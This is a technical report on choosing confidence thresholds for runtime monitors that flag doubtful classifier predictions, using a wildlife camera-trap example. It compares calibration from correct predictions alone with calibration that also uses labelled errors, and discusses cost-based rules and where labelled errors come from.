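# Setting monitor thresholds from a classifier's errors as well as its correct predictions

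## What a monitor's threshold decides

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, for example messages into spam and not spam. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, which learn from examples that people have labelled. A neural network returns a class for every input, and the class alone does not show whether it is correct. Engineers therefore sometimes add a runtime monitor, a component that accepts or rejects each prediction while the classifier is in use.

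In *Confidence Thresholds*, Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on photographs from camera traps (unattended cameras left out in the field) to estimate numbers of wallabies and pademelons on an island off Tasmania. It reached an accuracy of 94%, but checking its output by hand for about 119,000 images still took three people roughly two weeks, so the team tried discarding detections below a certain confidence. A monitor can also divide the work between machine and person. *deepBlastoid*, a classifier for images of blastoids (embryo-like structures grown from stem cells), uses a confidence measure to send the images it is likely to get wrong to human experts. In the running example here, a classifier names the animal in each wildlife photograph, and an ecologist looks at the doubtful ones.

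The monitor scores each prediction to decide which ones are doubtful. In this report, a higher score always means a more suspect prediction, though many papers run the scale the other way. The monitor rejects any prediction that scores at or above the threshold. The threshold therefore determines how much of the ecologist's time the system uses and how many misnamed animals end up in the count.

Two scores are common. The first is maximum softmax probability, the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class. A low value makes the prediction suspect. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The second is the distance between an input's activation vector (the values the input produces in one layer of the network) and those of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution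 Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) measures the distance to the k-th closest training vector, where k might be 50.

Neither number is the probability of an error. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its confidence was 91%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their classifier gave its wrong predictions an average probability of 80%. The probabilities were much more reliable for ranking predictions. Given one right and one wrong prediction at random, the right one had the higher probability 93% of the time. A softmax value of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without data on where right and wrong predictions fall on the scale, and the threshold has to be set from that data.

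### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose the wildlife classifier labels 1,000 photographs and gets 940 of them right. The counts below are invented, apart from the 94% accuracy.

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrong | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Prediction right | 47 | 893 | 940 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate is the share of correct predictions that the monitor rejects, here 47 of 940, or 5%. Specificity is the share of correct predictions that it accepts, 95%. The miss rate is the share of wrong predictions that it accepts, 24 of 60, or 40%, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that it rejects, 60%. Precision is the share of rejected predictions that were wrong, 36 of 83, or 43%.

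Unlike the others, precision depends on how often the classifier errs. If only 6 predictions in 1,000 were wrong and the monitor kept the same recall and false alarm rate, precision would drop to about 7%, and the ecologist would open about 14 photographs for each mistake found.

A looser threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more classifier errors. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that stores which neurons in one layer switch on for the training images that the classifier gets right. The monitor rejects a new image if its pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a set number of neurons. On a digit classifier with an error rate of 1.19%, a monitor that tolerated no difference rejected 7.66% of the validation images, and 10.70% of those were misclassified. With a tolerance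 of two neurons, it rejected only 0.6%, of which 31.66% were misclassified. Precision roughly tripled, but recall, calculated from these figures, fell from about 69% to about 16%. Which setting is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with an unnecessary review.

Research papers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a wrong prediction gets a more suspect score than a right one. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but does not ensure that it is easy to find.

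Precision and recall change meaning with the class a paper calls positive, so it also helps to check this when comparing papers. Dang and colleagues count unsafe predictions as positive, the convention followed here. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, count correct, accepted predictions instead, and divide by all familiar inputs to get recall. For the monitor in the table, with the same 24 missed errors, their definitions give a precision of 97% and a recall of 89%, while the definitions above give 43% and 60%.

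The measure called FPR95 is even more misleading, because papers define it differently. Sun and colleagues use it for the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses it for the false alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs that the monitor flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

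### Calibrating from one side or from both

Calibration here means choosing the threshold from data. (In machine learning, the word can also mean making stated probabilities match observed frequencies.) The standard method, normal-only calibration, sets the threshold from correct or normal examples alone. The ecologist would sort the 940 correct predictions by score and put the threshold where 47 of them fall at or above it. The monitor then accepts 95% of correct predictions, the usual target.

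Papers differ on what counts as normal. Dang and colleagues describe the custom as accepting 95% of correct predictions, while Sun and colleagues accept about 95% of all data from the training distribution, whether the classifier is right or wrong. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, the monitor accepts 950 of the 1,000 photographs and rejects 50 rather than 83, so the threshold is higher and the monitor catches fewer errors. The rule also treats the 60 misnamed animals as examples the monitor should accept.

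The normal-only approach controls the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. It is still reasonable, because correct predictions are plentiful and a threshold set from them assumes nothing about what failures will look like. Hendrycks and Gimpel thought that statistics from correct or familiar examples were often sufficient to detect errors and abnormal inputs. But when Sun and colleagues set their distance score's threshold to accept 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 18.5% of the photographs in one collection of scenes and 47.8% of those in another, a difference that the calibration data could not have revealed.

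Two-sided calibration sets the threshold using both correct predictions and labelled errors, which are inputs that the classifier is known to have got wrong because their true labels are available. The ecologist also scores the 60 mistakes and can then read off both the false alarm rate and the share of errors caught at any threshold. Suppose that lowering the threshold until the false alarm rate reaches 8% would raise the number of errors caught from 36 to 48. The ecologist would do 28 more needless reviews and correct 12 more labels, which may well be worthwhile. With normal-only calibration, the ecologist would know about the 28 extra reviews but not whether they came with any more corrections. Cheng and colleagues took a similar approach to two-sided calibration in 2018, when they used labelled validation images to decide how many differing neurons to tolerate.

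### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

So far the monitor's job has been to catch wrong predictions. Much of the research instead aims to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the classifier's training data. The two goals are easy to confuse because classifiers do get worse on unfamiliar inputs. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 studies of AI for camera traps and found that performance dropped by six to nearly seventy points on images from beyond the systems' training data.

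Still, an image's familiarity does not determine whether the classifier's prediction is correct. A wallaby in heavy rain may look like nothing in the training set, yet the classifier may still name it correctly, and rejecting that prediction wastes the ecologist's time. The classifier may also mistake a wallaby half hidden by grass for a possum, even in ordinary light at a camera that supplied training images. The case is simpler when an animal belongs to none of the classifier's classes, because any class it predicts is wrong.

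"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) gradually brightened CIFAR-10 photographs. At one brightness level, the classifier's accuracy had fallen by about 13 points, but it was still right more than 80% of the time. Whether such photographs count as out-of-distribution is subjective, but anyone with the true label can check whether a prediction is wrong.

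The choice of target changes which score looks best. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared scores from several research traditions by the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. For a vision transformer network on the ordinary test images of iWildCam, a dataset of camera-trap photographs, this average was 8.6% with maximum softmax probability and 18.8% with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations lie from the centres of the training classes. The distance score did better when the unfamiliar images had nothing to do with the task, such as everyday objects shown to a classifier of house numbers, and then only slightly (4.9% against 5.3%). Across the realistic range of failures, no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines.

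Such scores do not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that softmax scores measure uncertainty about which label to assign, and distance scores measure how atypical the activations are. Neither is the same as unfamiliarity. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has some feature that separates dogs from cats. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, softmax-type scores let through more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the customary 95% setting. This is a serious weakness for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but uncertainty about the label seems much closer to what one would want to measure when looking for errors.

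Guérin and colleagues tested whether these faults come only from immature detectors, or whether even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would fail to catch the classifier's errors. They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes; and SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers) with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained the familiar test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained the same test images after adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a classifier fail. Using two networks for each of the 27 pairs gave 54 cases. They simulated a perfect detector by reading off which images were unfamiliar, rejecting all of those and accepting everything else. They then scored its decisions against the classifier's actual errors.

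The median recall over the 18 new-class cases was below 0.93, so in more than half of them the perfect detector let through more than 7% of the classifier's errors. Recall was lower for altered and attacked images. Precision was always 1 for new classes, where every prediction is wrong by definition, but it was well below 1 elsewhere because the classifier got many of the altered images right.

A little arithmetic shows where the recall figure comes from. Every new-class image is an error and the detector catches them all, so its only misses are errors on familiar images. If a test contains *M* new-class images and *N* familiar ones, and the classifier errs on a fraction *e* of the familiar ones, then

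recall = *M* / (*M* + *eN*).

With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and an error rate of 8%, roughly that of these networks on CIFAR-10, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs has a recall of 1/1.08, or 0.93. With the 27% error rate that Dang and colleagues give for the same networks on CIFAR-100, its recall is 0.79. Recall therefore depends on the mix of images, and a benchmark with a high share of unfamiliar ones makes the detector look better than it is. If 10 of the 60 misnamed animals in the wildlife example belonged to species outside the class list and the other 50 were ordinary mistakes, a perfect detector would catch only those 10, a recall of 17% that no improvement in the detector could raise.

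Such a detector misses only errors on familiar inputs, and these are the easiest errors to collect. Running the classifier on a labelled test set finds them, along with their scores. Normal-only calibration doesn't use these errors or, in Sun and colleagues' version, treats them as normal. Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving misclassified images out of the data used to teach a monitor what is normal. If the errors are labelled as errors, the ecologist can use them to count how many half-hidden wallabies a given threshold would accept as possums. They provide much less information about species missing from the classifier's training data.

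## What labelled errors can and cannot change

Suppose the ecologist has settled on a score and will tolerate at most 5% false alarms. Only correct predictions count towards the false alarm rate, so the threshold stays at the 95% point of the correct scores, however many labelled errors the ecologist collects. A lower threshold would break the limit, and a higher one would catch fewer errors. The ecologist does learn from the labelled errors that the monitor misses 40% of them, which may be a reason to relax the limit or look for a better score.

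Statisticians have built algorithms on this fact. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, keep one kind of mistake below a limit and minimize the other. Applied to a monitor, their method would train the score on all the labelled errors and half of the correct predictions. It would then set the threshold from the ranked scores of the other half, slightly above the 95th percentile to allow for chance variation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the same procedure in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package for problems with several classes, also sets the threshold for each limit from held-out examples of the class that limit protects.

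In a made-up example, the scores of correct predictions follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of wrong predictions follow N(2,1), the same curve moved up by 2. The classifier errs on 5% of inputs. (Tong and colleagues use the same two curves, with equal numbers in each class.) If the threshold is the 95% point of the correct scores, it is 1.645, and the monitor misses the 36% of errors that score below it. With the same threshold, the monitor would miss 74% of errors if their scores had a mean of 1, and 9% if the mean were 3.

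### The best rule under a limit on false alarms

A more elaborate rule than a single cut-off might still catch more errors at the same false alarm rate. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out when this is possible. Let f₀(s) and f₁(s) be the densities of the correct and wrong predictions at score s. Their ratio f₁(s)/f₀(s) is the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a rule that rejects wherever this ratio exceeds some constant η catches at least as many errors as any other rule with the same false alarm rate.

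The proof in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) replaces the limit on false alarms with a penalty, minimizing the miss rate plus η times the false alarm rate. Rejecting a score s adds ηf₀(s) to this sum and subtracts f₁(s), so the sum is smallest when the monitor rejects exactly the scores where f₁(s) is greater than ηf₀(s). A rule with fewer misses and no more false alarms would have a sum below this minimum, which is impossible.

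In the example the likelihood ratio is e^(2s − 2), which rises with the score s. Rejecting high ratios is therefore the same as rejecting high scores, and no rule within the false-alarm limit catches more errors than the cut-off at 1.645. The same cut-off is best for error scores with any mean above 0, as long as the two curves have the same spread. Neyman and Pearson's first worked example is of this kind, and they pointed out that even knowing exactly how probable each alternative was could not improve the test. This seems to be the strongest case for normal-only calibration. If the limit on false alarms is a real requirement and higher scores do mean a higher likelihood ratio, labelled errors cannot improve the threshold.

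### Putting a cost on misses

The 5% is often only a custom, though. Neyman and Pearson compared the two kinds of mistake to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one, and left the balance between them to the investigator. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) gives factory examples. Missing dangerous bacteria in food could put a customer in hospital, while missing a bubble in the paint might only annoy them. False alarms matter more if the factory throws rejected parts away and a second inspection would catch the misses.

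Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, C_M the extra cost of missing an error rather than catching it, and π the error rate. Imagine lowering the threshold by a tiny step past the score s. The step adds false alarms in proportion to (1 − π)f₀(s) and catches errors in proportion to πf₁(s). It is worth taking if the errors it catches save more than the false alarms cost, which is when

f₁(s) / f₀(s) > C_FA (1 − π) / (C_M π).

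The same result holds for any set R of rejected scores, whether or not it comes from one cut-off. The expected cost per prediction is

C_M π + ∫_R [C_FA (1 − π) f₀(s) − C_M π f₁(s)] ds.

The first term is the loss from accepting everything. The total is smallest when R contains exactly the scores that make the bracket negative, and that condition is the inequality above. This is again a likelihood-ratio rule, with the losses and the error rate now determining the constant.

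For the two bell curves, the best threshold is 1 + ½ ln(19 C_FA/C_M). The next table gives costs per 1,000 predictions, with one false alarm as the unit.

| Cost of a miss | Best threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost at best threshold | Cost at 1.645 | Cost with no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 0.7% | 68.2% | 40 | 66 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 9.3% | 24.9% | 213 | 228 | 500 |
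| 100 | 0.17 | 43.3% | 3.4% | 580 | 1,850 | 5,000 |

When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, two-sided calibration reduces the combined harm of the two mistakes by about 7% compared with the customary threshold, which may not justify the labelling. The reduction is small because the customary threshold is best when a miss is about 5.2 times as bad, which is not far from ten. When a miss is a hundred times as bad, the reduction is more than two thirds, but the ecologist would have to review about 460 of every 1,000 photographs. When the two mistakes are equally bad, using a monitor with the customary threshold is worse than using no monitor.

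### Chow's rule and other aims

The cost rule is easier to apply when stated as a probability. The monitor rejects a prediction when its chance of being wrong, given its score, is above C_FA/(C_FA + C_M). If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 1 in 11.

Chow had published a rule of this form in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from rejecting. In Chow's rule, rejecting incurs the same loss whether the prediction was right or wrong. Suppose a review always takes the ecologist one minute, and a misnamed animal in the count does as much harm as eleven lost minutes. Catching a mistake then saves ten minutes net, so C_M is 10, C_FA is 1, and the ecologist should open any photograph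 with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong.

If the probabilities were reliable, nobody would need labelled errors to set the threshold. The probabilities would not even have to be exact. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability of a class is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But softmax values are often on the wrong side of the threshold, as the confident answers to random noise showed. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* concludes that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. The ecologist would then set one threshold for wallabies and another for possums, each using its own labelled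 errors.

Costs can also be hard to state, especially when the two mistakes have different units, such as minutes of work and a biased population estimate. Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives: limiting the error rate among accepted predictions, or fixing the share of predictions to accept. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a different threshold. The aims differ in the data they require, however. These are the results for the two bell curves:

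| Aim | Data needed to set the threshold | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% false alarms | Correct scores | 1.645 | 5.0% | 36.1% |
| Accept 95% of all predictions | All scores, without labels | 1.95 | 2.5% | 48.2% |
| At most 10% misses | Error scores | 0.72 | 23.6% | 10.0% |
| At most 1% errors among accepted predictions | Both, and π | 1.01 | 15.5% | 16.2% |
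| Lowest cost, a miss costing 10 | Both, and π | 1.32 | 9.3% | 24.9% |

Setting a limit on misses determines the threshold from the errors alone, whereas normal-only calibration uses only correct predictions. Dang and colleagues chose thresholds by F1 and g-mean, which require both kinds of example but don't state how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm.

### A wrong error rate or wrong error scores

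A threshold that depends on more quantities can go wrong in more ways. The error rate is easy to get wrong because people usually collect labelled errors by searching for them. Suppose the ecologist builds a calibration set with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions and doesn't correct for this. If a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the formula gives a threshold of −0.15 instead of 1.32. The monitor then rejects 56% of correct predictions, and the total loss is equivalent to 540 false alarms per 1,000 predictions, compared with 500 without a monitor. The remedy is to estimate f₀ and f₁ from the calibration set, but π from a random sample of the predictions the classifier makes in ordinary use.

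The rate can also change after calibration. If it falls from 5% to 1%, the best threshold rises to 2.15, with a cost of 72 per 1,000. The cost is 117 with the old threshold of 1.32 and 86 with the normal-only threshold, so the ecologist would have done better to ignore the labelled errors.

Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, studied a version of this problem on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, where censors delete an unknown share of the posts about strikes. They assumed that deletion changes the proportions of the two classes but not the distribution within each class. If deletion changes the ratio of the classes by some factor, the cost-minimising threshold on the likelihood ratio is off by the same factor. Even someone with every remaining post could not correct the threshold without knowing the deletion rate.

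A limit on one kind of mistake avoids the problem because it does not depend on the class proportions. Xia and colleagues illustrate this with the same two bell curves, weighting both kinds of mistake equally. If the second class goes from equally common to twice as common as the first, the threshold that minimises the weighted error drops from 1 to 0.65 and the false alarm rate rises from 15.9% to 25.7%. The threshold for a 5% limit stays at 1.65. On the Weibo data, five standard methods that minimise overall error wrongly dismissed between 67% and 100% of the strike posts as irrelevant. With a 20% limit on this mistake, the same methods dismissed between 15% and 20%.

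Mistaken error scores have a different effect, and can make the forecast wrong even when the threshold is nearly right. Suppose the ecologist calibrates on errors whose scores follow N(2,1), but the errors in use follow N(1,1) and so look more like correct predictions. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, the ecologist's threshold of 1.32 gives a loss equivalent to 402 false alarms per 1,000 predictions, close to the 399 given by the best possible threshold, 1.14. But the ecologist expected a loss of 213 and a miss rate of 25%, and the actual miss rate is 63%. If a miss counts as a hundred false alarms, the resulting threshold is itself badly off, with a loss of 1,430 when 910 was possible. A threshold meant to keep the miss rate below 10% would miss 39% of errors.

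The false alarm rate is the same in all these cases because it depends only on the correct predictions, so it is safer to promise than the miss rate. With these weaker errors, the two-sided threshold still has a lower loss than 1.645, which has a loss of 418 when a miss counts as ten false alarms and 3,750 when it counts as a hundred. An imperfect sample of errors can therefore improve a threshold even when the miss rate measured on it is far too low.

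### When error scores lie on both sides

All of this assumed that the likelihood ratio rises with the score. In Neyman and Pearson's second example it doesn't, because the two distributions have the same mean but the alternative has a wider spread. The best rule is then to reject everything far enough from the mean in either direction.

Suppose a monitor's scores for correct predictions follow N(0,1), and its scores for errors have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. Rejecting scores above 1.645 catches 21% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Rejecting scores below −1.96 or above 1.96 catches 33% at the same false-alarm rate. Lowering the single cut-off does not help much, and eventually makes the monitor worse than chance. At −1, it rejects 84% of the correct predictions but only 69% of the errors.

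A second cut-off helps only if errors are more common, relative to correct predictions, at low scores than at middling ones. Having some low-scoring errors is not enough. If half of the errors followed N(0,1), like the correct predictions, the likelihood ratio would still rise with the score and one cut-off would still be best. Any threshold that spared most correct predictions would also miss most of those errors. The ecologist could not tell from correct predictions alone whether a second cut-off would help.

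Errors can also lie in the middle of the score range. In the simulated factory data of Wheat and colleagues, healthy parts form three clusters in a row. The faults form a ring, or a sphere when there are more measurements, around the central cluster and between it and the other two. Scoring each part by its distance from the centre would place the faults at middling distances, with healthy parts both nearer and farther away, so the sensible rule is to reject a middle band of distances.

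An ROC curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves, can reveal such a problem. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) proves that the curve for the likelihood ratio is concave, so each further false alarm brings no more caught errors than the one before. The curve for another score may not be concave. A clear dip suggests that a single cut-off on that score wastes information, although a dip may just be noise when there are few labelled errors.

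Replacing the score with an estimate of the likelihood ratio makes a single cut-off enough again. In the example with the wider spread, the distance from 0 serves as the new score. Its 95% point among correct predictions is 1.96, so the ecologist can again set the threshold from correct predictions alone.

### Improving the score

Improving the score can help much more than improving the threshold. If a new score moved the mean of the errors in the first pair of bell curves from 2 to 3, the miss rate would fall from 36% to 9% with the limit on false alarms still at 5%. If each miss counts as ten false alarms, the weighted total of misses and false alarms per 1,000 predictions would fall from 228 to 91, whereas moving the threshold on the old score only lowered it to 213.

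In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) treated a classifier's correct and wrong predictions as the two hypotheses in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They changed two familiar scores, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance, to approximate the likelihood ratio. Each new score compares an input's distance from training examples that the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong. Heng and Soh tested the scores on CLIP, a network that classifies images by matching them to text, using ImageNet and six variants of it, such as sketches and distorted photographs. The average error rate among accepted predictions fell from 11.3% to 6.5% for Mahalanobis distance and from 9.8% to 5.9% for nearest-neighbour distance.

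These are large gains over weak starting points. A much simpler score, the gap between the network's two highest raw outputs, reached 5.7% without any labelled errors. Adding the new nearest-neighbour score to it lowered this to 5.0%. On a set of Amazon reviews unlike the training data, the best combination scored 13.6%, against 13.9% for maximum softmax probability alone. Labelled errors improved the score in these tests, but only modestly compared with the best score available without them, which is the relevant comparison when deciding whether to collect them.

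## Where labelled errors come from and how many are needed

The easiest labelled errors to get are the ones the classifier makes on its own training set. People have already labelled every image, so finding the errors takes only the computing time to run the finished classifier. But training removes most errors on these images. Guérin and colleagues used ResNet-34, a standard image network, which misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 0.25%. Its error rate on new images was about 8%, so 10,000 new images would yield around 800 errors.

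Those 127 images are also unusual, because the network still misclassified them after training had adjusted it towards their labels many times. When Guérin and colleagues plotted four of the classes in two dimensions, the correctly classified images formed compact clusters and the misclassified ones were clear outliers. A distance score would catch such outliers easily, but an ordinary error, such as the half-hidden wallaby, may lie well inside the possum cluster. A miss rate measured on training errors is therefore probably too low. Networks also tend to be more confident on images they have trained on, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions on training images will accept a smaller share in use.

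Training can also hide errors, because when a network learns a wrong label, its wrong prediction counts as correct. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 with 39.4% wrong labels. After two passes through the data, its predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels. After forty passes, they disagreed with only 0.6%, because the network had learned the wrong labels too.

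Even so, training errors can be useful for building a score. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) describes ConfidNet, an add-on network that learns to estimate how much probability a classifier gives to the true class. The paper compares training ConfidNet on the classifier's own training set with training it on a held-out tenth of the data. On handwritten digits, with a small classifier, precision averaged over all levels of recall was 57% with the training set and 33% with the held-out data. On CIFAR-10 it was 49.9% and 48.9%. An accurate classifier makes few errors on a small held-out set, which also gives ConfidNet far fewer correct predictions to learn from, so the gap may have little to do with whether the errors came from training or held-out data. On CIFAR-100, where the two sources held similar numbers of errors (roughly 2,000 and 1,700, by the reported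 accuracies), ConfidNet did slightly better with the held-out data.

### Errors on data the classifier has not seen

Held-out errors come from labelled images that the classifier never trained on. They arise in the same way as errors in use, provided the images come from the same cameras and seasons. Obtaining these images requires either labelling new ones or shrinking the training set, and shrinking the training set makes the classifier worse.

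Tuning need not take much data. In *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) tuned an error detector on part of a test set and evaluated it on the rest. In one experiment they tuned it on a tenth of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which included only about 46 errors because their ResNet-34 was 95.4% accurate. More tuning data generally helped, especially on CIFAR-100.

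Cross-validation gets held-out errors from the training set. The ecologist would divide the labelled photographs into, say, five parts, train a classifier on four of them, record its errors on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. With an error rate of 8%, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would yield about 4,000 errors instead of 127. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) traces the extreme version, which leaves out one example at a time, to 1968. Training four additional networks took Li, Fan and colleagues about 23 minutes on CIFAR, but the extra training could be impractical for a large model.

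These errors come from the temporary classifiers, each trained on less data than the one in use. The temporary classifiers' scores may also be on slightly different scales, so it is worth comparing the correct predictions from each part before pooling the errors.

A less obvious problem arises when related examples are split between the training and test data. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of errors in language models' reasoning, reports making this mistake in its cross-validation, which put a model's first attempt at a question in the training data and the retry in the test data. The detector could then recognise the question instead of using the reasoning, which inflated its results at naming the type of error. Camera traps often take several photographs of the same animal within seconds, so the ecologist should keep each burst in the same part of the split, and preferably all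 the photographs from each camera.

The temporary classifiers share most of their training data, too. *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (2025) found that results from different parts are therefore not independent, and that significance tests that ignore this are miscalibrated. The ecologist's 4,000 cross-validated errors may provide somewhat less information than 4,000 independent ones.

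### Altered and attacked inputs

Blurring or darkening labelled photographs can produce more errors. The altered photographs keep their original labels, so nobody has to label them again. But only those the classifier gets wrong count as errors, and ten blurred copies of the same photograph are not ten independent errors.

The main question is whether artificial errors resemble natural ones. Wheat and colleagues note that some factory defects are hard to reproduce, and that engineers can only create the kinds they already know about. Computing centres have a similar problem. According to *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026), many early fault detectors learned from labelled examples, some of them from faults that engineers had injected, but new hardware and workloads keep bringing new patterns.

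Adversarial attacks are a particularly poor substitute for ordinary errors because they are designed to make a network fail with high confidence, which makes their softmax scores look like those of correct predictions. If the ecologist mixed them into the calibration set and required a low miss rate, the threshold would drop far below the level needed to catch errors on half-hidden wallabies. The ecologist should leave them out unless somebody is likely to attack the camera traps.

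Artificial errors seem better suited to training a score than to measuring a miss rate. Whoever makes them chooses how severe they are and how many of each kind to include, so the share that a monitor catches depends partly on those choices.

### Errors found in use

The ecologist reviews rejected photographs anyway, and each correction adds a labelled error from the conditions that matter. In the running example, the ecologist opens 83 photographs and finds 36 errors. The other 24 errors are among the 917 accepted photographs, which nobody opens. Every known error therefore scores above the threshold, and the recorded miss rate is zero whatever the threshold. The ecologist can learn from these records that a higher threshold would have saved work, but not that a lower one would have caught more errors, so repeatedly recalibrating on them can only raise the threshold.

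Random audits remove this bias. Suppose the ecologist also reviews each accepted photograph with a probability of 10% and counts every error found this way as ten. This would add about 92 reviews per 1,000 photographs and uncover, on average, 2.4 of the 24 missed errors. The weighted count is right on average but very noisy, with an 8% chance that the audit finds no errors. Over 10,000 photographs, the audit would find about 24 errors, and the estimate of the 240 missed errors would usually be within 90 of the true number.

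*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) builds a complete procedure on such audits. The procedure is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the same weighting works for wrong predictions. The system first sends every input to a human expert. As labels accumulate, it estimates the miss rate at every possible threshold and adds a safety margin for chance. It then picks the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin stays within a limit, such as 5%. The margin is valid for all thresholds and times at once, so the system can keep checking without invalidating the guarantee.

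The expert must review everything at first, and the bound on how long this lasts grows roughly with 1/(γα²), where γ is the share of unfamiliar inputs and α the limit on misses. Halving α therefore roughly quadruples the bound. Auditing less often also widens the margin. The proof of the guarantee assumes that the inputs do not change over time. A successor, *ASAT* (2025), updates the score along with the threshold, but assumes that the expert's labels are always right.

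*Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) describes a monitor that needs a person to label an input only when it raises a warning. The monitor groups the activation vectors of each class into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. For each cluster of a new input's predicted class, it divides the input's distance from the cluster's centre along each dimension by the box's radius in that dimension, and keeps the largest result. The input's score is the smallest of these values across the clusters. Each class has its own threshold, which starts at 1, the edge of the box. If the score exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises a warning and a person supplies the label.

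If the label agrees with the prediction, the warning was a false alarm. The monitor changes only once its precision has fallen below 90%. It then moves the cluster centres to fit the new data and raises the threshold to

d* + (d − d*) × s*/s,

where d* is the old threshold, d is the score of the false alarm, s is the number of labelled examples of the class, and s* is a fixed number, usually 5% of the average class size. With a threshold of 1, a false alarm at 1.6 and twice s* examples, the new threshold is 1.3. If the label disagrees with the prediction, the example goes into a store for retraining. The system retrains a copy of the classifier when it has enough examples of a new class, or when the classifier's precision has dropped too far.

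Lukina and colleagues tested this on five image datasets with classifiers that knew only about half the classes at the start. The monitor could select up to 5% of the images for labelling, or 10% for one dataset. On four of the datasets, its average precision was the highest of the four strategies tested. On handwritten digits it was 81%, against 71% for a fixed softmax threshold and 48% for random selection. On a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, the monitor learned only 42 of the 47 classes, while the other three strategies learned all of them.

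Review bias may explain that shortfall. False alarms raise the thresholds, but no person sees the missed errors that could lower them. Precision, which Lukina and colleagues report, does not reveal this bias because it depends only on the warnings. Using part of the label budget for random audits would reveal the miss rate. The ecologist would also get fewer useful labels per request than in these tests, where about half the inputs initially belonged to unknown classes.

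### Wrong labels among the errors

An apparent error is a disagreement between the prediction and the label, and the label may be the one that is wrong. Suppose the classifier errs on 6% of photographs and the ecologist mislabels 1%, independently. Among 1,000 photographs, about 59 will be genuine errors with correct labels, and about 9 will be correct predictions that look wrong because the label is wrong. Wrong labels therefore account for about 14% of the apparent errors. If the classifier erred on only 1% of photographs, they would account for half.

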